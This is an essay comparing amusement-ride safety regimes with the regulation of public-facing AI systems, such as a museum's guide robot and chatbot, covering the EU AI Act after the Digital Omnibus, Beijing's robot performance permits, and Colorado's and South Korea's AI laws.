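Under ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Quality, Manufacture, and Construction of Amusement Rides and Devices* (2023), the maker of a new ride tests a prototype of the whole system as well as its parts. The maker works out, for instance, in what weather the ride must stop and when it may restart. It then writes a manual that explains how the ride moves, who should not ride, where attendants should stand, what they should check each day before opening, and how to get people off in an emergency.

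The maker must itself have successfully carried out each test in the manual, and the operator must "reasonably be expected to be competent" to perform it or have somebody else perform it. This is a good answer to the worry that a layperson can't judge an expert's machine, because the expert must devise checks that the layperson can manage. For the museum's robot, the maker might tell staff to press the stop button each morning and confirm that the arm freezes, then measure how far the hand reaches.

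ASTM International's current 2025 edition of F1193 applies to subcontracted manufacturing just as it does to the maker's own. It exempts off-the-shelf parts only if they are standardised, need no custom engineering and have to meet published specifications, test data or ratings. A language model is off the shelf, but its supplier is unlikely to have published ratings for how it behaves inside a robot among children. By F1193's logic, the model would not be exempt, and the robot maker would have to test model and robot together, which nobody did before the livelier update reached the museum.

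In Britain, section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies fairground equipment to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that it is safe when it is used to entertain the public. They must also test it, tell those they supply what it is designed for and the conditions under which it is safe, and send revised information if a serious risk becomes known.

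The general duty on makers of work equipment is narrower, covering only the times when a person at work is setting, using, cleaning or maintaining the equipment. A guide robot that nobody rides is probably not fairground equipment, so its maker would have only this general duty. Lawyers could argue about whether anyone at work is "using" a robot that moves among visitors by itself. The museum's visitors may therefore have less statutory protection against a careless maker than people on a fairground ride.

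Section 6 also relieves a supplier of its duty, to a reasonable extent, if the customer promises in writing to take specified steps that will make the equipment safe. A museum that signs a hire contract promising to keep children two metres from the robot may be taking over a safety task from the maker, and should make sure it has the staff to do it.

### What the operator does

ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Ownership, Operation, Maintenance, and Inspection of Amusement Rides* (F770, 2023 edition) requires operators to run programmes for operations, maintenance, inspection and training. The current edition, from 2024, has the same stated scope. The operator must write its own operating document for each ride, based on the maker's instructions, and make it available to everyone who works on the ride. The document covers each person's duties, general safety procedures, what to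 do in unusual conditions and how to evacuate.

The maker cannot write this document because it does not know the site. Drew Tewksbury, who runs an amusement business, warned in an article for IAAPA that the maker's manual alone does not satisfy F770, and that an injured customer's lawyer will probably go straight to the standard. A museum that only kept the robot's instructions for use on file would have the same problem. In its own document, the museum might specify which attendant stands at the ramp, how many children may gather round the robot, and who switches it off if a school party arrives early.

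Every day, before anyone rides, the operator inspects the ride and somebody signs for the inspection. It covers restraints, brakes, fences, exits and signs, and the ride must run through at least one complete cycle. If a malfunction, a modification or bad weather stops the ride unexpectedly, the operator must inspect it again and run it empty before letting the public back on. Staff learn each task by watching a trainer do it and then doing it themselves under supervision. The operator must promptly tell the maker about failures that it judges the maker should know of. The maker must evaluate any report of an incident involving a critical component and send its findings to every operator it knows of.

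In Britain, section 3 of the 1974 Act gives every employer a duty towards people who are not its employees. VisitBritain's *Health and Safety at Work Act* gives customers as an example. This duty is not limited to fairgrounds, so the law already requires the museum to protect visitors from the robot, so far as is reasonably practicable, whatever AI law may add.

Fairgrounds have much more guidance on what the duty involves. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and an industry committee wrote *Fairgrounds and amusement parks* (2017), known as HSG175, for makers, suppliers, ride operators, fair organisers and inspection bodies. HSE's *Employers of ride controllers* adds some instructions that would suit a museum well. Operators should regularly look up published information about accidents involving their type of machine, and they can't leave emergencies to the emergency services, who may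 be busy elsewhere. If a repair affects a safety feature, a competent design reviewer must review the repair.

### Who inspects, who permits and who can close a ride

British rides need an annual inspection by a competent person. HSE accepts inspectors registered under the Amusement Device Inspection Procedures Scheme (ADIPS) or under a separate scheme for inflatables. An operator that uses any other inspector may have to show how it assessed that inspector's competence. HSE's *Essential documentation* explains that a new ride undergoes a design review before its first season, along with a test of the actual machine to confirm the review. A ride that passes gets a Declaration of Operational Compliance, the nearest British equivalent to a permit. LTC, a British inspection body, says that its annual inspections cover control systems as well as structure and mechanics, and that the declaration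 lasts up to 12 months.

The industry runs the inspection scheme, ADIPS. According to HSE's *The Amusement Devices Safety Council (ADSC)*, a council of four trade organisations supervises the scheme, and a not-for-profit company registers the inspectors, handles complaints and manages the declarations. State inspectors make more selective checks. In its *National Fairground Inspection Team (NFIT) Sector Workplan 2022/2023*, HSE planned only 100 inspections, many of them chosen by type of ride. It planned to visit 50 Twists, a type of spinning ride, after a serious incident on one. Its inspectors can issue a prohibition notice, which closes a ride until the operator has dealt with the danger.

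Many American states issue ride permits themselves. IAAPA's *Ride Safety Regulation* recommends a public authority that can grant permits, periodic visits by a qualified inspector, and an investigation of any injury that requires an overnight stay in a medical facility. Pennsylvania goes further, with an advisory board that reviews new rides and monthly visits by state-certified inspectors at the owner's expense.

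The operator still has its own power to close a ride. F770 lets operators turn away anyone whose presence may endanger themselves or others, and the daily inspection would be pointless if a ride that failed it could open anyway.

### Gaps in the regime

Most of the gaps in the American system concern who inspects rides. The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission oversees rides that travel between fairs. In 1981 Congress removed its authority over rides permanently fixed to a site, an exception that critics call the "roller coaster loophole". IAAPA, the amusement industry's trade association, defends the exception by arguing that the park buys the ride, while the customer buys only the experience. The same argument could apply to a museum's robot, which is a reason to place duties on the operator instead of relying on consumer product law.

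In 1998 the CPSC warned about severe corrosion on the shoulder restraints of some rides from one Italian maker. About 17 of the rides were operating in the United States, at carnivals and permanent parks, but the agency had jurisdiction only over those that travelled.

State rules vary so much that sources disagree on how many states have them. IAAPA's website says that 44 regulate amusement parks, but its *Amusement Ride Safety* (2023) counts 48 with ride safety laws. Even where a law exists, it may provide little state oversight. The CPSC's *Directory of State Amusement Ride Safety Officials* (2015) recorded that Idaho had only electrical requirements and that Arizona left inspection to insurers and local governments. Kansas required annual private inspections but did not make parks share the reports with the state. It tightened its law only after a boy died on a water slide that the state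 had never inspected.

Florida sends state inspectors to permanent parks but exempts the largest ones. The exempt parks report their own serious injuries each quarter. They reported 12 for January to March, according to *New report shows theme park ride injuries so far in 2026* (2026) on the Disney fan site AllEars.

Britain has gaps too, since operators of children's rides in places such as supermarkets can certify their own equipment, according to Bacta's *ADIPS*, a page by the trade body that runs the arrangement. Those rides are probably the closest fairground equivalent to a robot in a museum, because they are small machines on premises whose owner has some other business.

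### How often rides hurt people

The usual source for injury rates is the *North America Fixed-Site Amusement Ride Safety Report, 2024 Update* (2025), which the National Safety Council, an American safety charity, produces for IAAPA. It estimates 1,495 injuries in 2024 at permanent parks in the United States and Canada, or 0.78 per million rides, compared with a ten-year average of 0.75. Of these injuries, 118 were serious, or about one in 16 million rides. An injury counts as serious if the person died or went straight into hospital for more than 24 hours for something other than observation. The other injuries needed medical treatment beyond ordinary first aid.

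These figures come from a voluntary survey of operators. The council counted 443 parks and attractions and scaled up the answers from the 164 that supplied the number of rides taken. Those 164 accounted for about 65% of all rides, which is good coverage, though parks that had a bad year may have been less willing to reply. The survey leaves out travelling fairs, water parks and inflatables, so it would not count another accident like Dreamspace V.

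The CPSC estimated from hospital data that about 37,000 people went to emergency rooms in 2015 after injuries on amusement rides, but its category includes bouncy castles and mechanical bulls. The ride safety researcher Kathryn Woodcock found in a 2014 study that the true number of ride injuries was less than two thirds of what such data suggest. Even after that correction, the hospital count could be many times the survey's. Woodcock concludes in *Ride accident reporting still piecemeal, June 2026* (2026) that reporting remains fragmented. HSE calls its own figures for injuries to the public at fairgrounds unreliable because so many reports are wrong or in the wrong category.

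Operators in the survey said that guests' behaviour contributed to 66% of injuries, technical faults to 15% and operation to 9%. But HSE attributes the vast majority of accidents on fairground rides to poor maintenance or poor operation. Operators and HSE may be counting different things, and HSE states in its own work plan that ride failure or incorrect operation causes very few of the injuries in valid reports. The 66% still deserves some suspicion, because operators who blame guests are also clearing themselves.

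Serious injuries on permanent rides are rare, but it is hard to say how much the division of tasks contributes, since better engineering, insurers and fear of lawsuits also make rides safer. The best argument for the division is that it prevents failures like the one at Chester-le-Street, where each organisation assumed that another had checked the anchors. A signed inspection sheet makes that assumption harder to maintain.

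### Beijing's permits for robot performers

The closest existing equivalent for AI machines is a trial scheme in Beijing E-Town, a development zone in south-east Beijing. On 20 August 2026 the zone gave three companies permits for robot performances. Xinhuanet's *全国首个具身机器人演出“沙盒审批”试点落地北京经开区* (2026) reports that the scheme began with seven robots, 14 full-time safety officers and 16 remote cameras. The robots include a humanoid that dances and interacts with people, and four that play real instruments as a band.

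"Sandbox approval", as officials call it, lets a company try out a product that does not fit existing rules, within limits that officials supervise. The company applies, passes a review, runs its trial and finally seeks approval to leave the sandbox. Ordinary approval checks a business against existing standards, as Wu and Li (2026) explain in *全国首个，具身机器人演出“试错空间”落地北京经开区*, and the rules for performances assumed human performers.

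Han, Yue and colleagues (2026) report in *北京经开区创新举措助力机器人表演规范化 具身机器人演出有了“入场凭证”*, a People's Daily article, that a company with a permit must still file each show in advance and that officials review its plan and content. During the show, the regulator receives live video and the robot's location and operating data, and the system raises an alert if something looks abnormal. Trained safety officers attend, and electronic fences keep robots within bounds at fixed venues. A register links each robot to a company and a safety officer.

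| Task | Fairground ride | Beijing scheme, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Test the design | Maker; in Britain a design reviewer too | No separate task for the maker |
| Write the manual | Maker | No requirement reported |
| Write rules for the site | Ride operator | Company files a plan for each show |
| Check the machine daily | Ride operator, with a signature | No requirement reported |
| Inspect it independently | Registered or state inspector, often yearly | Review on entry; no technical inspection reported |
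| Permit it to open | State permit, or a British declaration | Entry permit, then review of each show |
| Watch it in use | Attendants | Safety officers, cameras and live data |
| Close it | Ride operator or regulator | Regulator responds to alerts; no stopping rule reported |
| Warn other operators | Maker, by bulletin | No requirement reported |

The scheme requires closer supervision than ride regulation does. Fairgrounds do not send HSE live feeds from their rides, and two safety officers per robot is a high level of staffing. But the scheme's checks on the machine itself are much weaker. The entry review covers who is responsible, information security, what the robot may express, the safety officers and the company's long-term plans. The reports mention no independent inspection of the robot's hardware or software, and no new check after an update.

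The scheme also puts the maker and the operator in the same category. One of the three companies performs with a robot built by Unitree, a large Chinese robot maker, and has developed more than 20 custom routines for it. Like a ride operator, the company depends on the maker's knowledge of the machine, but none of the reports mentions any duty on Unitree to supply that knowledge. Because the scheme covers commercial performances, a robot that only greets museum visitors would probably fall outside it, though officials plan to extend the approach to commercial services and other fields.

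The scheme has covered only seven robots for a few months, which is far too little to show whether it prevents injuries. It does show that a regulator can require robot operators to file in advance and supply live data, at least while there are so few of them. Most museums could not provide fourteen full-time officers for seven robots.

### Is a robot enough like a ride?

In both the museum and the fairground, a specialist makes the system, a non-specialist operates it, and the public is exposed to the risk. The ride safety regime manages this difference in knowledge without requiring showmen to become engineers.

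The public's position is slightly different, though. Riders queue, pass a sign and get past an attendant who can refuse them, and F770 assumes that they accept the inherent risks an ordinary prudent person would know about. A museum visitor who turns a corner and meets a robot has not accepted any risk. The museum can narrow this difference by giving the robot a marked area that people enter deliberately.

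Software updates are the most obvious objection to the comparison. A roller coaster that passes inspection in March is much the same in July, apart from wear and repairs, but the museum's robot changed overnight. The ride trade's rules on modifications partly answer this objection. LTC defines a safety-critical modification as any alteration to hardware or software that departs from the original design specification. F770 requires a new inspection and an empty run when a modification interrupts the ride's operation. An overnight update doesn't interrupt operation, so a museum should copy LTC's broader wording.

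Whichever rule it copies, the museum must know when an update has happened. It could ask for a contract that gives it advance notice and the right to stay on the version it has tested. If the model supplier will not agree, the museum can repeat its trial as soon as it learns of a change and keep the robot away from visitors until the trial is finished. This is inconvenient, but ride operators accept a similar inconvenience when they run a roller coaster empty to test it.

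Rides are less predictable than they seem, because they carry people. This weakens another objection, that a ride repeats one cycle while a robot with a language model may hear anything and do something new in response. HSE lists several things that even a well-designed control system may not detect, such as whether a passenger is tall enough, fit to ride or able to brace properly. Designers respond by limiting what can happen whatever the passenger does. IAAPA explains that ride standards assume large adults will try to reach out of the vehicle, so designers have to allow for the space their arms could sweep.

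A robot maker can do something similar by capping the arm's speed, force and reach in a part of the system that the language model cannot override. Nobody then has to predict every conversation to know that the arm will stay within those limits. This approach works less well for speech, because physical limits cannot stop a chatbot from giving a wheelchair user the wrong entrance. The nearest equivalent is to limit which questions the chatbot may answer and which pages it may use.

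The lack of an agreed inspection method is a more serious problem. A ride inspector can use an established technique to look for cracks in a weld and compare the result with the maker's acceptance criteria. No comparable agreed test exists for the robot's model and arm together, so a certificate for the whole robot might mean little. Ride inspection also took time to develop. ASTM first approved F770 in 1982 and F1193 in 1988, long after fairgrounds had started using powered rides. HSE's inspections in 2021/22 still found problems with the choice of crack-detection techniques and the competence of some testers.

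That history is only mildly reassuring to a museum opening next month, but much of the robot can be inspected in ordinary ways, including its stop button, batteries, stability on a ramp and the force of its arm. The museum can have those parts inspected and keep people out of reach of whatever remains untested. If the maker cannot offer any test of the combined system that the museum could perform or commission, F1193's standard is a good reason for the museum to hire a simpler robot.

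Finally, all copies of a robot may share one fault. Rides can also share a fault, even across several models from one maker, as the corroded restraints showed, and HSE's visits to 50 Twists are a sensible response to a problem found on one. Usefully, a report from any site is then evidence about all the others. But steel corrodes at different speeds in different places, so the first failure usually gives other operators some time to respond, whereas a bad update can reach every robot in the country on the same night.

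Makers can recover some of that time by releasing an update to a few robots first and waiting before sending it to the rest. Inspection should change too, because an inspector who examines 50 robots with identical software learns about 50 sets of joints and batteries but only one program. It would make more sense to examine each new version thoroughly once, before release, and leave each museum to check its own robot, barriers and staff.

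## Statutory duties: which public uses of AI the law covers

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by their purpose, and most of the public-facing systems that museums, shops and councils use fall outside its main safety duties. In Britain, by contrast, anyone who operates a fairground ride has safety duties because the machine is a ride.

### How the Act sorts AI systems

The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and education institutions. The main safety duties apply to high-risk systems. Transparency duties apply to systems that might mislead people, such as chatbots, and almost no duties apply to everything else. The levels can overlap, so a high-risk system that interacts with the public must also meet the transparency rules.

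An AI system is high-risk when it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, and one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I requires an outside body to assess that product. A system can also be high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and essential services.

The developer's stated purpose usually determines whether Annex III covers a system. Under the Act, that purpose is the one given in the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation. The same chatbot software would be covered if it were sold to screen job applicants, but not if it were sold to answer questions about opening hours.

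A system with a listed use is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, this exception never covers a system that profiles people, which means using their personal data to assess things such as behaviour or performance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these rules but are not binding. The final version was due by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines*.

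When a system is high-risk, Article 26 requires its deployer to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, use suitable input data, monitor the system, and keep its logs. The deployer must also report dangers and serious incidents, inform workers and people subject to the system's decisions, and cooperate with regulators.

### Five public uses

The museum's website chatbot is not high-risk, because it is not part of a product covered by the Annex I safety laws and Annex III does not list answering questions about tickets and access. A wrong answer could send a wheelchair user up a dangerous ramp, but that does not change the classification.

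The guide robot is harder to classify. It is a machine with a moving arm, so it could be high-risk as a product if its AI is a safety component. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, narrowed that term to exclude AI that only assists users or adds convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The software that detects people and stops the arm clearly has a safety function. The language model handles conversation, but if its livelier answers make the arm swing wider, its failure could also injure a child.

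Article 26 does not apply to the museum if the robot is not high-risk, or if it is high-risk only as a machine. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery into a section of Annex I to which most of the AI Act, including Article 26, does not extend. The Commission must instead add AI safety requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Those requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on how makers design, document and monitor their systems and report incidents, but they need not reflect Article 26. The robot maker will therefore get new duties, but the museum may not.

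This could change if an update let the robot detect boredom from visitors' faces so that it could shorten the tour. The European Commission's transparency guidelines treat every emotion recognition system as high-risk unless the Act bans it. The museum would then be deploying a system with a use listed in Annex III, and Article 26 would probably apply to the museum.

The Act classifies a shop's face recognition camera by its purpose. A camera that compares every customer's face with a database of suspected shoplifters performs remote biometric identification, which is high-risk. The Act defines this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a reference database. A camera at a staff entrance that checks whether an employee is who she claims to be performs biometric verification, which Annex III excludes from its high-risk uses.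 The Act's ban on live face recognition in public places covers only law enforcement purposes, so it does not normally apply to a shop protecting its own stock.

An exam-marking tool is high-risk because Annex III covers AI that evaluates learning outcomes. A college could not easily avoid this classification by having a teacher confirm each mark. Cuatrecasas explains that, under the draft guidelines, a tool that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation is not merely preparatory. A suggested mark is surely an evaluation. The college would have a better case if the tool only sorted scanned papers by candidate number.

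Annex III also lists AI that classifies emergency calls or decides which calls should get help first. An ambulance service that uses such AI is therefore the deployer of a high-risk system. Callers are in the weakest position of the people in these five cases, because they cannot see how the software ranked them and have no time to challenge the ranking.

| System | High-risk? | Who must tell the public about it under the Act | Does Article 26 apply? |
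|---|---|---|---|
| Museum chatbot | No | Provider, now | No |
| Guide robot | No, or only as a machine | Provider, now | No, unless it also has a listed use |
| Face recognition at a shop door | Yes, if it searches for people in a database | Deployer, once Article 26 applies, if the system helps decide how to treat them | From 2 December 2027 |
| Exam-marking tool | Yes | Deployer, once Article 26 applies | From 2 December 2027 |
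| Emergency-call sorter | Yes | Deployer, once Article 26 applies; provider now, if the system talks to callers | From 2 December 2027 |

A college that marks history papers with AI will thus have stricter duties under the Act than a museum whose robot can hit a child. The reason is that EU machinery law already covered moving arms, while no EU law specifically covered automated marking. But machinery law mostly sets duties for makers, and does not regulate who stands beside the robot or how many children may gather round it.

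### Transparency: who must tell the public

Article 50 contains the Act's transparency duties. The provider of a chatbot or robot must design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI no later than the start of the interaction. A museum that uses a chatbot company's product does not have this duty unless the museum is itself the provider.

The provider need not tell people what is already obvious. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this exception does not apply where the general public, including vulnerable people such as children, can use the system. That holds even for a metal robot, although the Commission accepts that visible mechanical parts help to make it obvious that the robot is not a person. The robot should therefore tell visitors that it is an AI system, in words a child can understand, and do so again if someone asks. A musical tone, the word "assistant" or a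 sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough by itself.

A deployer can undermine the provider's AI notice. For example, the museum might rename the chatbot "Emma from Visitor Services", add a photograph of a smiling employee and let a ticket banner cover the AI label. Visitors may well think they are writing to a human employee. Because the provider built the notice correctly and the rule does not directly bind a museum that is only a deployer, an authority might have to rely on consumer law against misleading practices.

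Article 50 binds deployers in a few situations that could easily arise in a museum. A deployer must inform people when a system infers their emotions or categorises them by their biometric data, which includes facial images. The Commission gives the example of an exhibition room where cameras assign visitors to age groups, with a notice at every entrance. A robot that estimated a visitor's age from her face to choose between the children's and adults' tours would need a similar notice. The Act does not require the notice to explain why the system is there, though data protection law may.

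Deployers must also label deep fakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble real people, things or events and would falsely seem authentic. If the museum shows an AI-generated film in which a long-dead fossil hunter describes her finds, it must disclose that AI made the film. Works that are evidently artistic or fictional may carry a more discreet notice that does not spoil the display. But under the Commission's guidelines, if a deep fake is both creative and informative, its informative purpose takes priority, so a museum film that teaches people about fossils needs the ordinary label.

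A realistic film of a living dinosaur is a more difficult case. The guidelines exclude dragons because nobody could mistake them for something real, but dinosaurs did exist. Adults know that nobody filmed one, but a five-year-old may not, and the guidelines tell deployers to consider whether children in the likely audience would believe what they see. The museum could reasonably argue that visitors do not expect real footage, but labelling the film is so easy that the museum has little reason to rely on that argument.

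The last duty covers AI-written text that an organisation publishes to inform people about matters of public interest. A council that publishes AI-written news about a flood must label it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

### AI literacy: a duty for nearly every deployer

Article 4 applies to almost every deployer, whatever the system's risk level. Since February 2025 it has required providers and deployers to address their staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to recognise the harm it can cause. Originally, they had to take measures to ensure, as far as possible, a sufficient level of literacy. Since the Omnibus, deployers must take measures "to support the development" of literacy, but are expressly not required to guarantee any particular level for any individual. The European Parliament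 and Council explain that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones.

The duty extends to other people who operate or use the system on the deployer's behalf, so the museum must think about volunteers and the rental firm's attendant as well as its own employees. It must also consider the people it will use the system on. A sensible training session on the robot would cover how far the arm reaches, how to stop it, what children tend to do near it and which kinds of answer it often gets wrong. A general video about artificial intelligence would do little to prepare the attendant.

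Article 4 is much weaker than the fairground standard F770, which requires supervised practice. A museum could comply with Article 4 even if its attendant had never pressed the stop button.

### The timetable after the Omnibus

The Omnibus was the first formal set of amendments to the Act (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postponed the high-risk duties but left the transparency duties mostly on schedule.

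| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI literacy; eight banned practices |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus, including the milder literacy duty |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI "nudification" and AI-made child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marks for content from generative systems that were on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses in Annex III, including Article 26 |
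| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The ban on nudification covers a deployer only if it uses a system for that purpose. If a museum's photo booth, meant to dress visitors in Roman clothes, once produced an indecent picture by accident, the museum would not have broken the ban, but it should still switch the booth off.

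For some systems, the delay will last much longer than the table suggests. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that once a developer has lawfully sold one unit before then, later units of the same type and unchanged design are exempt too. A shop could therefore install a face recognition system in 2029 and have no Article 26 duties if the developer sold the first copy in November 2027. How long the exemption lasts will depend on whether regulators treat ordinary model updates as significant changes, since AI products change often. An exam tool or call sorter intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

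The Omnibus did not amend Article 26, but it requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying it, with particular attention to smaller firms and local public authorities. It also simplifies the fundamental rights impact assessment that some deployers must carry out under Article 27. National authorities will supervise most deployers. The Commission's AI Office supervises a deployer only for certain systems, and only when the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group.

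### Fines

Under Article 99, a deployer that breaches Article 26 or its Article 50 duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a banned practice, the maximum is €35 million or 7%. Small and medium-sized enterprises face the lower of the two amounts. The Omnibus extends this treatment to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger firms, except for banned practices. If a museum with a turnover of €4 million counts as a small enterprise, its maximum fine for an unlabelled deep fake would be €120,000.

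Article 99 sets no maximum fine for failing to support AI literacy, so any penalty depends on national law. Each member state also decides how far authorities may fine public bodies, so a council-run museum might face no fine where a private museum would.

### The dispute over the delay

The European Parliament and Council justify the delay on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Some critics think the Omnibus should have gone much further. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". In her view, they have mostly given the EU more time.

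Others object that the public is unprotected in the meantime. Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, reports in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that large technology companies lobbied for simpler rules and more time, while some civil society organisations saw a retreat from hard-won consumer and human rights.

Raposo is right that postponing a duty does not make it lighter. An ambulance service will face the same Article 26 in December 2027 that it would have faced in August 2026. But "cosmetic" seems wrong for some deployers. Every deployer has a milder literacy duty, and deployers of robots that are high-risk only as machines will not have to comply with Article 26 at all.

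The delay is easier to defend for developers than for deployers. A developer needs to know which tests its system must pass, and the standards that specify them are late. Some of a deployer's duties also depend on the developer's work, such as following instructions for use, which the developer must first write. But an ambulance service does not need a technical standard to put a trained person in charge of its call sorter, keep the logs or suspend the system when it looks dangerous. The EU could have started those duties on time and postponed the rest.

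### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado passed the first comprehensive US state AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The original law would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the replacement, SB 26-189, drops that duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties for both developers and deployers. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

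Colorado's governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the campaign group EPIC, describes the original law as covering access to jobs, health care, education, housing and other necessities. A guide robot makes no such decisions, and neither does a chatbot that gives out opening hours. Exam-marking software might be covered if the marks decide who gets a college place.

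The new Colorado law is the clearest recent example of a US state law that explicitly places duties on deployers. Tech Jacks Solutions groups Connecticut with Colorado as states that rely on disclosure to consumers. Neither state's approach does much to protect people from physical injury by a machine.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* says the law imposes transparency duties on generative and high-impact AI, and safety duties on the most powerful models. High-impact AI is AI that significantly affects human life, safety or fundamental rights. Because this definition mentions safety directly, it might fit the museum's robot better than the EU's list does, but that depends largely on how officials apply it.

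The Korean law divides businesses into "development" and "utilization" operators. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) warns that these categories do not match the EU's providers and deployers, and that an EU provider or deployer could be either kind of Korean operator. A Korean museum that offers visitors a generative chatbot may therefore have to tell them about the AI, whereas in the EU the chatbot company would have to do so.

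Enforcement has barely begun. Park (2026) reports that fines can reach 30 million won but that the government is deferring them for a year. According to the US International Trade Administration, the grace period lasts at least a year and also covers investigations, except after serious harm such as loss of life. This delay is milder than the EU's because the duties already exist and a death can still lead to an investigation.

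### The laws that apply in the meantime

The AI Act expressly preserves EU rules on data protection, consumer protection and product safety, and allows member states to give workers stronger protection (consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*).

Data protection law helps the shop's customers most. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A shop can hardly get explicit consent from everyone who enters. The GDPR also gives students some protection by restricting significant decisions that software makes without human involvement. The museum is covered if the robot's camera records visitors or the chatbot stores their conversations.

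Consumer law forbids traders from misleading customers about the main characteristics of what they sell. If a chatbot wrongly tells a visitor that the museum has a lift and she buys a ticket because of it, she may have a complaint even if the chatbot's provider complied with Article 50. Product safety law gives the robot's maker duties concerning the arm, the batteries and the stop button, but does little to control how the museum uses the robot.

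The delay probably leaves emergency callers least protected, so the objection to it is strongest in their case. Data protection law limits what the service may do with a caller's information, but it does not ensure that the software recognises a heart attack. Until Article 26 applies, callers depend on the service's professional standards, any national health rules and the law of negligence.

EU workplace safety law protects the attendant who works beside the robot but not visitors, who must rely on national law. In Britain, section 3 of the 1974 Act covers visitors. The EU's AI Act may also apply to the English museum, because it covers deployers outside the EU when the system's output is used inside the EU. If the museum offers its chatbot in French to schools in Calais, it should assume that Article 4 applies. If it also built the chatbot, it should assume that it must ensure those schools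 are told they are using AI.

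## Intended use: following the developer's instructions and altering the system

A museum that offers its English chatbot to schools in Calais may be using it in a way the developer never planned or tested. The further a deployer moves from the developer's intended uses, the more responsibility it takes on, and under the AI Act it can end up with the developer's duties.

### What the developer must write down

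Under the Act, a system's intended purpose covers "the specific context and conditions of use" as well as the task. If a developer sells an exam-marking tool for history papers written in English by sixteen-year-olds, a college that uses it to mark physics papers is going outside its intended purpose, even though the college is still using it to mark exams.

Article 26(1) requires the deployer of a high-risk system to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to use it according to the instructions for use. The college would have to make sure that its examiners know the instructions and that the tool's settings match them.

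Following the instructions does not always protect a deployer. According to the European Commission's account of Article 26(5), deployers must suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a serious enough risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what the instructions must contain. They must state the intended purpose, the accuracy the developer measured, and anything foreseeable that could reduce it. They must describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could endanger people, including foreseeable misuse, and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups. They must also cover human oversight, maintenance and software updates, log collection, and any changes the developer has already planned and assessed. All of this must be clear and comprehensible to deployers.

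The marking tool's developer might report in the instructions that the tool agrees with experienced examiners less often when a student writes in a second language. The college could then have a teacher mark those papers.

The museum has no right to such a document, because its chatbot is not high-risk and its robot could be high-risk only as a machine. It can still use Article 13 as a list of things to ask for.

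### Limits set by contract

For systems that are not high-risk, the limits on use come mainly from contracts. Companies that supply language models publish usage policies, which their customers must follow to keep access. The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has applied since 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses such terms.

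Anthropic's policy covers anyone who submits inputs to its products, including the end users of other companies' products built on its Claude models. A museum that rents a chatbot may have no direct agreement with Anthropic, so in practice its contract with the chatbot company determines which of Anthropic's rules bind it. Whatever that contract says, the museum could lose the chatbot, because both Anthropic and the chatbot company can cut off access when somebody breaks their rules. The museum should therefore ask which model its chatbot runs on and read the model supplier's policy.

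Anthropic requires every consumer-facing chatbot to disclose that it is AI, at least in the interface or at the start of each session. This rule would stop a museum from passing its chatbot off as "Emma from Visitor Services", though Article 50 of the AI Act might allow it. OpenAI bans deceit and impersonation but has no separate rule about disclosing that a chatbot is AI.

Both companies require human review when the stakes are high. OpenAI bans automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as education, housing, medicine and essential government services. Under Anthropic's rules, a qualified person with the authority to change the output must review it before anyone relies on it as advice or uses it to carry out a decision. The person affected must also be told that AI helped to produce it. These rules cover grading exams that decide admission, graduation or certification,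 except multiple-choice tests.

General information is exempt from this check, so a council's chatbot could explain what an eviction notice is. But a qualified adviser would have to check any advice about a tenant's own notice before the tenant saw it. The chatbot therefore couldn't give that advice immediately at midnight, even though the council may have wanted it for that purpose.

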